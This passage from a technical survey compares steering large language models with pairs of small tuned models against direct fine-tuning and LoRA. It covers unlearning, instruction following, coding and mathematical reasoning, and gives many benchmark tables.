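| Gradient ascent, small pair | 38.6 | 41.0 | 75.0 | 82.1 |
| "I don't know" answers, direct | 38.1 | 85.0 | 82.5 | 87.7 |
| "I don't know" answers, small pair | 36.3 | 72.4 | 78.7 | 86.9 |

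With gradient ascent, the pair of small models preserved knowledge of real authors much better than direct tuning did. But direct tuning preserved more knowledge of the other invented authors under all four objectives that Huang and colleagues tried. Teaching the large model to answer "I don't know" damaged it least on these measures. The reversed objective therefore probably explains most of Ji and colleagues' advantage. Huang and colleagues' method also damaged the model badly in Ji and colleagues' tests.

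Later work supports training small models on the material instead of against it. *UCD* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson, 2025) steered Llama 2 13B with two 7B models, one tuned on news articles to forget and the other on articles to keep. On questions about the articles to keep, the steered model scored 43.9, compared with 46.2 for a model retrained without the unwanted articles and 34.3 for NPO with protective training. It also reproduced the unwanted articles about as often as the retrained model. Suriyakumar and colleagues needed four H200 GPUs to steer a 70B model and could not run the direct methods on eight. LoRA would need much less memory, as the proxy-tuning experiments showed, but the model might forget less well.

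In *Divergence Decoding*, Merchant and Levy (2026) got similar results with pairs of models of about 1B parameters. Steering beat earlier methods clearly on TOFU and slightly on questions about news, but it was less effective at suppressing word-for-word passages. Simple filters can do well at that task, and even a table of three-word sequences worked in some cases, though it failed almost completely on TOFU. For TOFU, they tuned one small model on all the authors and the other on only those to keep. There were nine times as many authors to keep as to remove, so a model tuned only on the unwanted ones would have differed from its partner in amount of training as well as content.

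They also warn against forgetting too much. An economist might want a model to forget the 2008 financial crisis to test how it would have forecast the economy beforehand. If a fair forecast at the time put the chance of a recession at 20%, a model steered too strongly would give a lower figure.

Direct unlearning has improved too. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) tests methods on Llama 3.1 8B with the same share of authors to forget. Out of 100, gradient ascent scored 54 for utility and 2 for forgetting, while the paper's method scored 72 and 77. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025), also a direct method, reports a better balance of forgetting and utility on TOFU than its baselines, which include Ji and colleagues' published results. The damage direct unlearning did to the large model was a strong argument for subtraction in 2024, but it is a weaker argument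 against these newer methods.

### Permanence

Steering leaves the unwanted material in the large model's weights. Huang and colleagues asked their steered model in which genre Hina Ameen, one of the invented authors, mainly writes. At a strength of 1, the value used in training, it wrongly answered mythology. At 0.2, it gave the supposedly forgotten answer, geology, word for word, and at 5 it produced gibberish.

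The pair of small models protects a large model only while the operator runs all three together. Anyone with the large model's weights can run it alone, so the pair can't protect a model whose weights are published. Reversing the sign of the shift that the pair applies steers the large model towards the unwanted text. Users of a hosted service can't remove the pair, but a fault could disable it, so the service should stop answering if the small models stop responding.

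Steering is also poorly suited to meeting a legal duty to delete data. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite the European Union's right to be forgotten as a reason for unlearning, but suppressing personal data in the output doesn't erase it from the weights. Ji and colleagues' assistant, a small model trained to memorise exactly the material to be forgotten, adds a second copy that the operator has to keep for as long as the service runs. Huang and colleagues' tuned model avoids adding a copy because it learns not to produce the material.

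Direct safety tuning can also be undone, but that takes some work, whereas removing a pair of small models takes none. The uncensored models in the SecDecoding tests exist because other developers tuned away the safety training of published models.

Merchant and Levy make the change last by training the large model to reproduce the steered predictions on the material to be forgotten. Unlike gradient ascent, this training has a definite end point, when the model's own predictions match the steered ones. The tuned model kept most of the benefit of steering and beat earlier direct methods on TOFU. Sampling many answers to the same question recovered no more of the forgotten information from it than from a model that had never seen the material. After training, the large model runs at its normal speed without the small models, but the developer needs the hardware to tune it.

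An operator who controls the weights also benefits from being able to remove the pair. Huang and colleagues point out that one large model can serve different users with different small models, so the operator doesn't have to store several versions of the large model. The operator can retrain the small expert when a new jailbreak appears, or withdraw it if it refuses too much. The operator can also audit the pair by running the same prompts with and without it and recording which tokens the shift changed.

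A separate LoRA adapter offers most of these advantages with less computation per token, but unlike a pair of small models, it can't be reused with a larger model.

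## Checking instruction-following, code and task accuracy against fine-tuning

Following instructions, programming and solving problems require knowledge and skill as well as a suitable tone. Most evidence on how well steering provides these comes from papers from 2023 and 2024 on Meta's Llama 2. Steering brought Llama 2 close to its directly tuned versions on open-ended requests, but left it far behind them on arithmetic and programming. It did worse on some newer models.

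### Gap closed

In their proxy-tuning experiments, Liu and colleagues measured how much of direct tuning's improvement steering achieves:

gap closed = (steered − untuned) / (directly tuned − untuned)

All three scores are for the same large model. A value of 0% means steering did not help, and 100% means it worked as well as direct tuning. The value can be negative or above 100%.

They steered Llama 2 13B and 70B with the 7B chat model and its untuned version, then compared the results with Meta's own 13B and 70B chat models. They used four benchmarks:

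- AlpacaFarm has 805 open-ended requests. GPT-4 compares each answer with one by an older OpenAI model, and the score is the share of wins.
- GSM consists of arithmetic word problems. The last number in the answer counts as the result.
- ToxiGen gives the model a list of hateful statements about a group. The score is the share of toxic continuations, so lower is better.
- TruthfulQA has 817 questions, many of them misleading, in a multiple-choice and an open version. The open score is the share of answers that two classifiers rate as both true and informative.

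These are the scores at 70B, with the gap closed calculated for each test:

| Test | 7B chat alone | 70B, untuned | 70B, steered | 70B chat | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| GSM | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
| ToxiGen | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% |
| TruthfulQA, open | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |

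Liu and colleagues report that their method achieves, on average, 88% of the gain from direct tuning at 70B and 91% at 13B. (The rounded scores give 87% and 92%.) The share varies widely by task. It is about half on arithmetic, which the 121% on open TruthfulQA partly offsets in the average. With each test capped at 100%, the 70B average would be 83%.

The untuned model's low scores also make the gap easy to close. When Liu and colleagues asked the untuned 13B model for actors who had started on Broadway, it repeated a line from a Yahoo Answers page until it ran out of space. Almost any chat tuning would fix this, and such basic failures probably account for most of the gap on AlpacaFarm and ToxiGen. Liu and colleagues included no worked examples in the prompts because the chat models had trouble following the examples' format. They also cite research in which long, carefully written prompts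 made untuned models surprisingly good at following instructions. An untuned model with such a prompt would be a harder baseline to beat.

### Does the large model help?

Scoring the 7B chat model alone shows how much of the improvement depends on the large model. If its scores replace those of the steered 70B model in the formula, the average gap closed is 76%, compared with 87% for the steered model. At 13B, the small chat model alone closes 87% of the gap and the steered model closes 92%.

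A stricter measure starts from the small expert:

(steered − expert) / (directly tuned − expert)

| Test | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 19% | 70% |
| GSM | 36% | 31% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 26% | 27% |

This measure doesn't work for the other two tests, because the 7B chat model scores a perfect 0% on ToxiGen and does better than both larger chat models on open TruthfulQA. The large model does contribute something, since steering beat the 7B chat model on every test except ToxiGen, where it was 0.1 points worse at 13B and equal at 70B. But on arithmetic and multiple choice, steering achieved only about a third or a quarter of the improvement a developer would get by replacing the 7B chat model with a larger one.

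A 70B model steered with a 7B pair performed about as well as a tuned 13B chat model on three tests. The steered model scored 88.0 on AlpacaFarm, 32.0 on GSM and 59.2 on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, compared with 87.3, 32.4 and 61.6 for the chat model. It was clearly better only on open TruthfulQA, with 85.1 against 80.4. The steered system runs 84 billion parameters for every token, more than six times as many as the 13B model.

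### Truthfulness

On open TruthfulQA, the steered models gave more true answers than the chat models of the same size, but slightly fewer informative ones.

| Model | True | Informative |
|---|---|---|
| 13B, untuned | 56.9% | 90.7% |
| 13B, steered | 90.5% | 91.4% |
| 13B chat | 87.3% | 93.0% |
| 70B, untuned | 60.0% | 93.6% |
| 70B, steered | 92.3% | 92.8% |
| 70B chat | 85.8% | 93.8% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that steering may preserve knowledge that direct tuning damages. Changing a model's weights can erase some of its knowledge, and other researchers have found that instruction tuning sometimes lowers scores on knowledge tests. Steering does not change the large model's weights, so it cannot erase the knowledge stored in them.

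The other results don't fit this explanation well. If the 70B chat model's knowledge were damaged, its score should also have been lower on the multiple-choice version, but it beat the steered model there by 9 points. The 7B chat model also beat the 70B chat model on the open version, though it is unlikely to know more.

The steered models may answer more cautiously than the large chat models, which could explain both results. Liu and colleagues found that, on these questions, steering most raised the probability of words such as "There" ("There is no scientific"), "common" ("is a common myth") and "provide" ("I cannot provide"). Such phrases reject a misleading question or avoid answering it, which helps in an open answer but not in choosing between four options.

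### Code

For programming, Liu and colleagues used Code Llama 7B Python as the expert and the untuned Llama 2 7B as the anti-expert. Meta made the expert by training Llama 2 7B further on general code and then on Python.

The coding tests were CodexEval, which asks for 164 short Python functions, and 200 problems from DS-1000, a collection of Python questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. Each model wrote 20 programs per problem, and test cases checked whether they worked. The score, pass@10, estimates how often at least one of ten programs is correct.

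| Model | CodexEval | Gap closed | DS-1000 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B code model alone | 68.9 | | 53.6 | |
| 13B, untuned | 33.7 | | 26.2 | |
| 13B, steered | 65.7 | 71% | 42.8 | 54% |
| 13B code model | 78.6 | | 56.9 | |
| 70B, untuned | 62.0 | | 43.9 | |
| 70B, steered | 70.7 | 32% | 50.6 | 28% |
| 70B code model | 89.2 | | 67.6 | |

Steering nearly doubled the 13B model's score on CodexEval, but the 7B code model alone still scored higher. The 7B model did better than the steered system in three of the four cases, once by 11 points. The exception was the 70B model on CodexEval, where the steered system scored 1.8 points higher, or about three problems out of 164.

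Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to the limits of general pretraining, but another cause is probably that the small pair can pass on only what the 7B model learned. When Meta trained the 70B model directly on the same kind of code, it had ten times as many parameters to learn with, and it reached 89.2. This may be why steering closed less of the gap at 70B than at 13B. The untuned 70B model was already almost as good at CodexEval as the 7B expert, so the expert had little to add.

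Developers should therefore always run the small expert alone on the same test.

### Single tasks, and LoRA

Liu and colleagues also tuned models themselves, each on a single task, with about 88,000 training questions for TriviaQA and 7,500 problems for GSM. This is their only experiment that compares steering with LoRA.

| Model | TriviaQA | GSM |
|---|---|---|
| 7B expert alone | 55.8 | 40.6 |
| 13B, untuned | 36.8 | 6.6 |
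| 13B, steered | 55.9 | 43.9 |
| 13B, LoRA | 66.0 | 32.4 |
| 13B, full tuning | 59.5 | 51.0 |
| 70B, untuned | 45.2 | 9.6 |
| 70B, steered | 62.7 | 53.9 |
| 70B, LoRA | 75.3 | 63.0 |
| 70B, full tuning | 63.1 | 67.9 |

The 70B model clearly helped. Steered, it beat the 7B expert alone by 7 points on trivia and 13 on arithmetic, while the steered 13B model beat the same expert by only 0.1 and 3.3 points.

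Steering closed an average of 87% of the gap between the base 70B model and the fully tuned one. On TriviaQA it closed 98% of that gap, but only 58% of the gap between the base model and one tuned with LoRA, because LoRA did much better than full tuning. The result depends on the baseline, which should be the best direct tuning method the developer could use. LoRA on the 13B model also beat the steered 70B model on TriviaQA, 66.0 to 62.7, and took only a tenth longer to train than the 7B expert.

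TriviaQA is also a fairer test of whether steering preserves knowledge, because sounding cautious doesn't help a model when the answer has to match a name. The steered 70B model did no better than the fully tuned one. LoRA's large lead could mean that full tuning damaged some knowledge, but if so, LoRA preserved far more of it than steering did.

Steering beat LoRA in one case, by 11.5 points on GSM at 13B. Liu and colleagues suggest that LoRA works less well when the training answers look very different from what the untuned model would write. The GSM answers are long solutions in an unusual format, while trivia answers are short and familiar.

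Poor LoRA settings may be a simpler explanation. The 13B model is almost twice as large as the 7B model, so it is surprising that it did worse with LoRA than the 7B model did with full tuning. Liu and colleagues took their LoRA settings, including a learning rate of 0.0001, from an earlier project and don't report searching for better ones. The choice of learning rate can affect LoRA much more than full tuning. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which tests small models on recognising unsafe prompts, LoRA was 3.4 points less accurate with a learning rate fixed in advance than with the best rate, while full tuning lost only 0.2 points.

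*A Better Start for Language Models* (2026) warns that a badly tuned LoRA makes any rival method look good. The paper therefore tries three learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.001 before comparing LoRA with its own method, and stops training early if results on held-out text get worse. In the Baseten experiments, the best rate was close to 0.001, ten times the rate Liu and colleagues used. That higher rate might not suit Llama 2, but the 13B result is only weak evidence that steering can beat a well-tuned LoRA.

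The GSM experiment also shows that copying a format is easier than solving the problem. Nearly all of the steered models' answers followed the format of the training solutions, but only about half were correct. The first problem in the test concerns Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18 a day. The steered 13B model multiplied the four eggs by seven days, subtracted 28 from 13 to get 15, and answered $30, all in the correct format. The same model got the right answer when Liu and colleagues steered it with the chat pair instead.

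### What pretraining and tuning each contribute

Mitchell and colleagues used steering to separate the effects of a larger pretraining run from those of tuning at a larger scale. For Llama 2, they compared these four systems:

| | Tuning learned at 7B | Tuning learned at 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining at 7B | 7B chat | 7B base + (70B chat − 70B base) |
| Pretraining at 70B | 70B base + (7B chat − 7B base) | 70B chat |

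The system in the lower left is ordinary steering with a pair of small models. The one in the upper right has no practical use, because anyone who has the 70B chat model could run that model instead, but it shows what tuning at a larger scale adds to a small model's knowledge.

They did the same with Llama 1 (7B and 65B) and Falcon (7B and 180B). Llama 1 had no tuned version at 65B, so they used a 33B one for the large-scale tuning. Each system answered 256 everyday requests and 256 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 again counted factual errors and rated helpfulness. They scaled both measures so that the small chat model scored 0 and the large chat model scored 1.

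On average across the three families, a large pretrained model with small-scale tuning achieved almost 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy, but improved helpfulness less. A small pretrained model with large-scale tuning improved helpfulness more than accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that larger pretraining mainly adds factual knowledge, while larger-scale tuning mainly makes answers more helpful.

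The measurements depend heavily on GPT-4. To check its fact-checking, Mitchell and colleagues had people judge whether 100 answers contained any factual error. GPT-4 agreed with them on only 61, when guessing would give about 50. The researchers then examined 30 of the disagreements and found that GPT-4 was right in 77% of them. If this holds for all 39 disagreements, GPT-4 was wrong about roughly nine of the 100 answers, plus any that both it and the human judges got wrong. That accuracy is probably good enough for comparing averages. The researchers did not check the helpfulness scores this way, and GPT-4 may partly reward a tone that larger chat models are better at.

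This division explains several of the proxy-tuning results. A 7B chat model has learned to answer questions and to refuse to continue hateful statements, so its shift is enough to make a 70B model do the same. For trivia, the 7B expert supplies the short answer format and the 70B model supplies more facts. But for programming, further training adds a lot of knowledge, and the 7B expert can learn less of it than a 70B model could. The same may be true of solving arithmetic problems step by step, if a 70B model learns more from chat tuning than a 7B model does.

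AlpacaFarm fits less well with the idea that knowledge comes from pretraining and helpfulness from tuning. It measures something close to helpfulness, so steering the 70B model with a small pair should have added little over the 7B chat model, but it achieved 70% of the possible improvement. The idea is therefore a tendency rather than a rule, and correct answers are also usually more helpful.

### Which tokens steering changes

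In Liu and colleagues' tests, steering with the chat pair changed the untuned 13B model's top choice for 13.5% of tokens on GSM, 17.3% on AlpacaFarm, 18.0% on open TruthfulQA and 24.6% on ToxiGen. Steering therefore kept the large model's top choice for at least three quarters of the tokens on each benchmark, even in answers that look completely different from what the model would have written alone.

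For arithmetic, Liu and colleagues also measured how much steering raised the probability of each chosen token, separating the left and right sides of every equation in the answers. In "16 − 3 = 13", the left side requires deciding what to calculate, and the right side is the only correct result. The average increase was 0.131 on the left and 0.056 on the right, a statistically significant difference. They take this as a sign that steering contributes more to reasoning steps than to stating facts.

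Part of the difference may come from how predictable the tokens are. Once a model has written "16 − 3 =", it probably gives "13" a high probability even without steering. If that probability is already 0.95, steering can raise it by at most 0.05. On the left side of an equation, several continuations are reasonable, so a token's probability has more room to rise. The measurement shows where steering makes the most difference, but not whether the small pair supplies good reasoning or only prompts the large model to write out steps it could already work out.

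### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole 2024 comparison on a large model from 2025 or 2026, with the small expert, LoRA and full tuning as baselines. The nearest independent test is the one by Xie and colleagues on eleven classification and multiple-choice tasks, in which the small expert alone always did better than plain proxy-tuning. These are the shares of full tuning's gain that each method achieved, calculated from their average accuracies:

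| Large model and expert | Steered | Expert alone | LoRA on the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 13B and 7B | 89% | 90% | 91% |
| Mistral 7B, v0.2 and v0.1 | 35% | 78% | 82% |
| Qwen3, 14B and 8B | −11% | 77% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 32B and 14B | 55% | 78% | 61% |

The Llama 2 result is almost the same as the averages of 88% and 91% in the proxy-tuning paper. With the newer models, steering closes much less of the gap. LoRA does better than steering in all four cases, and a search over learning rates might have improved it further, since Xie and colleagues list only one.

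The models' different starting points probably explain much of the decline. The Llama 2 models had no chat tuning and scored little better than guessing on several tasks, so a large part of the gain came from learning to answer in the required form. The newer models had already learned this, so the expert only had to learn how to correct the small model's own mistakes, which may differ from the large model's.

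Suppose the small model wrongly leans towards "no" when asked whether a sentence is grammatical, and tuning corrects this by raising the logit of "yes" by 3. If the large model has no such bias and prefers "no" by 2 for an ungrammatical sentence, adding the shift makes it prefer "yes" by 1. Something like this may have happened on CoLA, a set of questions about grammar, where Qwen3 14B scored 84.9% untuned and 69.3% when steered by an 8B expert that scored 85.0% alone.

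*Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model* (2025) combines pretrained and fine-tuned versions of a model with an aligned version, which has had further training on human preferences. The paper includes proxy-tuning as a baseline.

| Test | Pretrained | Aligned | Proxy-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (the GSM arithmetic problems) | 27.2 | 56.8 | 44.5 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 38.1 | 35.2 | 44.0 |
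| PopQA (factual questions) | 15.3 | 31.2 | 22.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 5.1 | 10.4 | 1.4 |
| Science | 29.8 | 60.6 | 11.4 |

Proxy-tuning closed 58% of the gap between the pretrained and aligned models on arithmetic and 45% on factual questions. It beat both models on BBH but did worse than the pretrained model on the last two tests. MMLU-Pro is multiple-choice with up to ten options, so guessing would give about 10%. A score of 1.4% probably means most answers were not in a form the scoring program could read. A developer should read some of the answers before concluding that steering has damaged a model's knowledge.

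The arithmetic result for Llama 3.1 8B steered by a pair of 1B OLMo models is more encouraging, but there is no directly tuned model to compare it with, so how much of the gap to fine-tuning the steering closed is unknown.

Very small pairs may not be good enough for following instructions. *Cross-model Control* (2024) tests proxy-tuning with a pair of TinyLlama models of 110 million parameters each. The paper's method trains a single small network together with Llama 2 7B and then adds it to other large models, much like Portable Reward Tuning. This method did better than proxy-tuning with the same number of trainable parameters, which the paper attributes to the limits of the tiny untuned model. The paper treats LoRA as the upper bound for both methods.

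## Carrying over reasoning learned by reinforcement learning

Reasoning models write long solutions before answering, in which they try different approaches and check their results. Developers often train them with a kind of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts many mathematics or programming problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

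Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute for a large model, which has to write all the attempts itself. According to *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026), each training step takes longer as the maximum solution length grows, and a solution is scored only once it is finished. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) note in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* that even a 1.5B model can need thousands of GPU-hours. Training only a small model this way and using it to steer a large one could therefore save a great deal of compute.

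Reasoning is also a hard test for steering because one badly chosen step can make the rest of a solution wrong, whereas a badly chosen word in a review spoils only one phrase. On arithmetic word problems, proxy-tuning closed only about half the gap to a directly tuned 70B chat model.

### How many tokens the training changes

Steering is more likely to work if reinforcement learning changes only a few of a model's token choices. Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RAST*, tested this on solutions that a trained version of Qwen 2.5 32B had written to 50 competition problems. At each token, they gave the untuned 32B model the solution so far and checked whether its most likely next token matched the one the trained model had written. The two matched 95.2% of the time. The figures for 14B and 7B models were 95.6% and 96.0%.

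Suppose a trained model writes "so x = 4. Let me check", and the untuned model would have written "The answer" after the full stop. The test counts a mismatch at "Let", but probably none at "me" or "check", because by then the untuned model is continuing the trained model's sentence. The test therefore counts the places where the two models would choose different tokens, but doesn't measure how different their solutions would become. The trained model's solutions to such problems average 659 tokens, so the 32B model would have chosen a different token at about 30 points in each.

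Ouyang and colleagues found that the mismatches mainly involved words that start a check, a new approach or a return to an earlier step. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) also finds that reinforcement learning substantially shifts only a small fraction of next-token predictions. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025), an untuned model did significantly better when it was given the first tokens of a solution and continued from there. Those tokens came from a model with a simplified version of the weight changes learned in training. This suggests that a few early choices matter a lot, though the opening of a solution may also contain its main idea.

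### RAST's results on mathematics

RAST is proxy-tuning at a strength of 1, with an expert trained by reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues steered Qwen 2.5 32B with pairs of smaller models in three sizes and compared it with a published 32B model that other researchers had trained directly. The tests range from arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) to American school contests (AMC and AIME) and university science (Minerva).

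| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, untuned | 68.6 | 3.3 | 52.5 | 21.0 | 33.1 | 93.1 |
| 32B, steered by 1.5B pair | 73.7 | 12.5 | 54.7 | 25.1 | 36.7 | 93.3 |
| 32B, steered by 7B pair | 79.0 | 16.4 | 58.4 | 32.0 | 41.7 | 94.4 |
| 32B, steered by 14B pair | 80.7 | 18.3 | 65.2 | 34.2 | 43.5 | 95.3 |
| 32B, trained directly | 81.3 | 27.6 | 69.6 | 33.6 | 44.9 | 95.7 |
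| 7B expert alone | 76.3 | 15.6 | 55.9 | 25.9 | 39.5 | 91.9 |
| 14B expert alone | 78.2 | 14.4 | 58.7 | 32.2 | 42.9 | 94.6 |

On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the 14B pair closed 95% of the gap to direct training. On AIME, which is much harder, it closed 62%. The AIME figure is uncertain because the untuned model answered each of the 30 problems only once and got one right (3.3%). If it had gotten three right, the pair would have closed 47% of the gap. The other scores are averages over 32 attempts.

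Most of this performance comes from the small experts. The 7B expert alone scored 76.3 on MATH500, and adding the 32B model raised that by less than three points. Averaged over the six tests, steering beat the expert alone by 2.8 points with the 7B pair and 2.7 with the 14B pair. The 32B model steered by the 7B pair did about as well as the 14B expert alone, but it uses 46 billion parameters per token instead of 14 billion. A developer who can train a 14B model would do better to run it alone.

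The directly trained model may also be a weak baseline. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tested another model, which other researchers had trained from Qwen 2.5 32B by reinforcement learning, and it scored 95.8 on MATH500. They graded answers differently, but their score for the untuned model was lower than in RAST (61.1), so lenient grading alone is unlikely to explain the higher score. Steering would have closed much less of the gap to that model.

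RAST also improved other large models. Steering Llama 3.1 70B with an 8B pair raised its MATH500 score only from 26.2 to 33.1, but its GSM8K score rose from 56.1 to 82.2. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that scores on these two tests improved most because the expert had trained on similar problems. Steering a 14B Qwen model with a 7B pair raised its average score on three programming tests from 62.1 to 66.5. The paper does not report scores for the expert alone or for a directly trained large model in either case, and both are needed to judge how well RAST worked.

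### The size difference

The same expert closes less of the gap when the large model is bigger. These are averages over the six mathematics tests:

| Expert | 7B large model | 14B large model | 32B large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45% | 37% | 27% |
| 7B | | 84% | 63% |
| 14B | | | 85% |

(For the 1.5B pair and the 32B model, *RAST* prints 84% on Minerva, but the scores give 33%, which is the figure used here.)

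When steered with the 7B pair, the 32B model beat the 14B model on all six tests. But direct training improves a 32B model more than a 14B one, and steering with the small pair can't provide that extra improvement.

The 1.5B expert may do worse partly because of its prompt. Its developers trained it with a simpler prompt than the one used for the other experts, since it had trouble with the chat format. Ouyang and colleagues say that their steering prompt did not match this training prompt, which made the gains smaller. But they also say in their appendix that they followed the training prompt for this expert, so it is unclear how much a mismatch reduced the gains.

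They also compared the shifts from different pairs by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two shifts point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Pairs with more similar shifts closed more of the gap. Combining several shifts didn't help. Steering the 32B model with all three pairs at once gave 75.6 on MATH500, five points lower than with the 14B pair alone.

### The memory that RAST saves

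Ouyang and colleagues estimate that RAST halves the GPU memory in the best case. They assume that reinforcement learning needs three copies of the model in 16-bit format, with the optimizer's averages moved to ordinary memory. The weights then take up

- 32 × 2 × 3 = 192 GB for a 32B model
- 14 × 2 × 3 = 84 GB for a 14B model

Intermediate results add to both. Some reinforcement-learning algorithms need only two copies, which lowers both figures but not their ratio.

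The saving applies only to training. In use, the weights of the 32B model and a pair of 14B models take up 120 GB, or 92 GB with a pair of 7B models. The directly trained model needs 64 GB.

### Long reasoning in a model that lacks it

RAST's solutions are fairly short, mostly 300 to 1,500 tokens. Zhang and colleagues' method, ThinkLogit, is meant to produce the longer reasoning typical of models such as DeepSeek-R1, which often go back over earlier steps. Their main expert has only 1.5 billion parameters, and its developers trained it by distillation, or ordinary fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions. The anti-expert is the same small model before this fine-tuning, and the large model is again the untuned Qwen 2.5 32B.

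Each solution could use up to 8,192 tokens, and results were averaged over eight attempts. GPQA contains PhD-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500, hardest level | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, untuned | 14.6 | 8.3 | 57.2 | 44.7 | 36.9 | 48.3 |
| 1.5B expert alone | 16.2 | 18.8 | 51.2 | 47.5 | 28.9 | 36.2 |
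| 32B, steered | 22.5 | 19.2 | 62.2 | 55.3 | 41.8 | 54.1 |
| 32B, distilled directly | 45.8 | 35.0 | 76.9 | 72.7 | 55.6 | 75.4 |

The steered model beat both the large model and the expert on every test, though on AIME 2025 it beat the expert by only one correct answer out of 240. Steering with an expert about one-twentieth its size raised the untuned 32B model's average score from 35.0 to 42.5.

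Direct tuning still did far better. The distilled 32B model in the table averaged 60.2, so steering closed 30% of the gap. That model was trained on 800,000 examples, but another 32B model, tuned on only 1,000, averaged 51.7. Tuning on 1,000 examples takes little computation, so steering makes sense here mainly for someone who can't tune a 32B model at all.

The steered model did much better with a larger, 7B distilled expert, scoring 35.8 on AIME 2024 and 69.9 on AMC and closing 68% and 64% of the gap, respectively. Zhang and colleagues do not give the 7B expert's own scores, so we can't rule out that the large model contributed little to these results.

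They also tried two 1.5B experts trained by reinforcement learning. Steering the untuned 32B model with an expert trained on a single problem raised both AIME scores by 2.9 points. Steering the distilled 32B model with the other expert raised its scores by 1.7 and 2.9 points. Each gain is four to seven more correct answers out of 240. The method can apparently improve a model that already reasons well by a little, but these tests are too small to show how much.

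The small pair added only about a tenth more parameters, and all three models fit on the same two 46 GB graphics cards. Generation slowed from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens per second, probably because the three models ran one after another. The steered model also wrote longer solutions, which further increased the time per answer.

To apply the Qwen expert to Llama, OLMo and EXAONE models, Zhang and colleagues matched the expert's tokens to each large model's by spelling. Hayase and colleagues warn that such matching can distort predictions, but all three large models improved on MATH500, EXAONE by 25.9 points.

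### Training the expert on both models' mistakes

The expert's shift can also push the large model away from a correct solution. Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent this by training the 1.5B expert further on 10,000 pairs of solutions, using direct preference optimisation. Each pair had a correct solution from one model and a wrong one from the other, and training favoured the correct solution whether it came from the large model or the expert.

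The steered model's average rose from 42.5 to 43.5. It improved on the mathematics tests overall but lost 1.7 points on programming, probably because all the training problems were mathematical. On AMC, training the expert on just one model's mistakes made steering worse. The steered model scored 62.2 without the extra training and 63.7 with both kinds of pair, but 57.2 when the large model was wrong in every pair and 51.9 when the expert was.

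### Where long solutions go wrong

Errors have more chances to build up in a long solution. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* examines 100 failed solutions by reasoning models and finds the first error at widely varying positions. This problem isn't specific to steering, but Zhang and colleagues describe three failures in which steering seems to keep the model going when it should stop or change course:

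- In a geometry problem, the model set up the right equations but missed the idea needed to solve them. It repeated the same derivation in different words for over 1,000 tokens and then guessed.
- In a game in which players remove one or four counters, the model correctly worked out that the player to move wins with 21 counters left. It then listed 21 as a losing position. This hid the repeating pattern, so it went back to working through the positions one by one and ran out of space.
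- In a puzzle about digits in a grid, the model made a false assumption and reached the contradiction 18 = 9. Instead of dropping the assumption, it kept rechecking the example in the question.

The expert has learned to write words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" when it is uncertain. Its shift can make the large model write them too, but it can't supply the missing idea, and it may prompt these words where the large model has no reason to reconsider. Zhang and colleagues suggest reducing the strength of the shift when the text starts to repeat itself, but did not test this.

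Steering did better than two methods of forcing a model to write more, so its gains do not come from length alone. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the end of an answer with "Wait", the model often repeated its conclusion. Adding a long worked example to the prompt made answers longer but less accurate.

### Reasoning about images

Xiao, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *ProxyThinker*, applied the same formula to models that take images as well as text. They used a strength of 0.5 and steered the 32B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 7B experts trained by reinforcement learning. The untuned models here could already follow instructions. These are the results with VL-Rethinker, the best expert overall:

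| Model | MathVista | MathVerse | MathVision | MMMU | R1-Onevision-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B expert alone | 74.9 | 54.2 | 32.3 | 56.7 | 47.2 |
| 32B, untuned | 74.7 | 53.8 | 38.4 | 67.5 | 49.4 |
| 32B, steered | 78.1 | 55.1 | 39.2 | 67.1 | 52.5 |
| 32B, trained directly | 78.8 | 56.9 | 40.5 | 65.6 | 50.8 |
| 72B, untuned | 74.8 | 55.1 | 38.1 | 68.0 | 52.0 |
| 72B, steered | 78.1 | 58.6 | 39.5 | 68.5 | 54.4 |
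| 72B, trained directly | 80.3 | 61.7 | 43.9 | 68.8 | 57.9 |

Steering helped on the first three tests, which are about mathematics, and on R1-Onevision-Bench, which covers several subjects. With the 72B model, it closed between 24% and 60% of the gap on these four tests. On MMMU, which depends more on knowledge, steering made no clear difference, and neither did training the 72B model directly.

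The large model matters more here than in RAST. The steered 32B model beat the expert by 7 points on MathVision and 10 on MMMU, but the untuned 32B model already had most of that lead.

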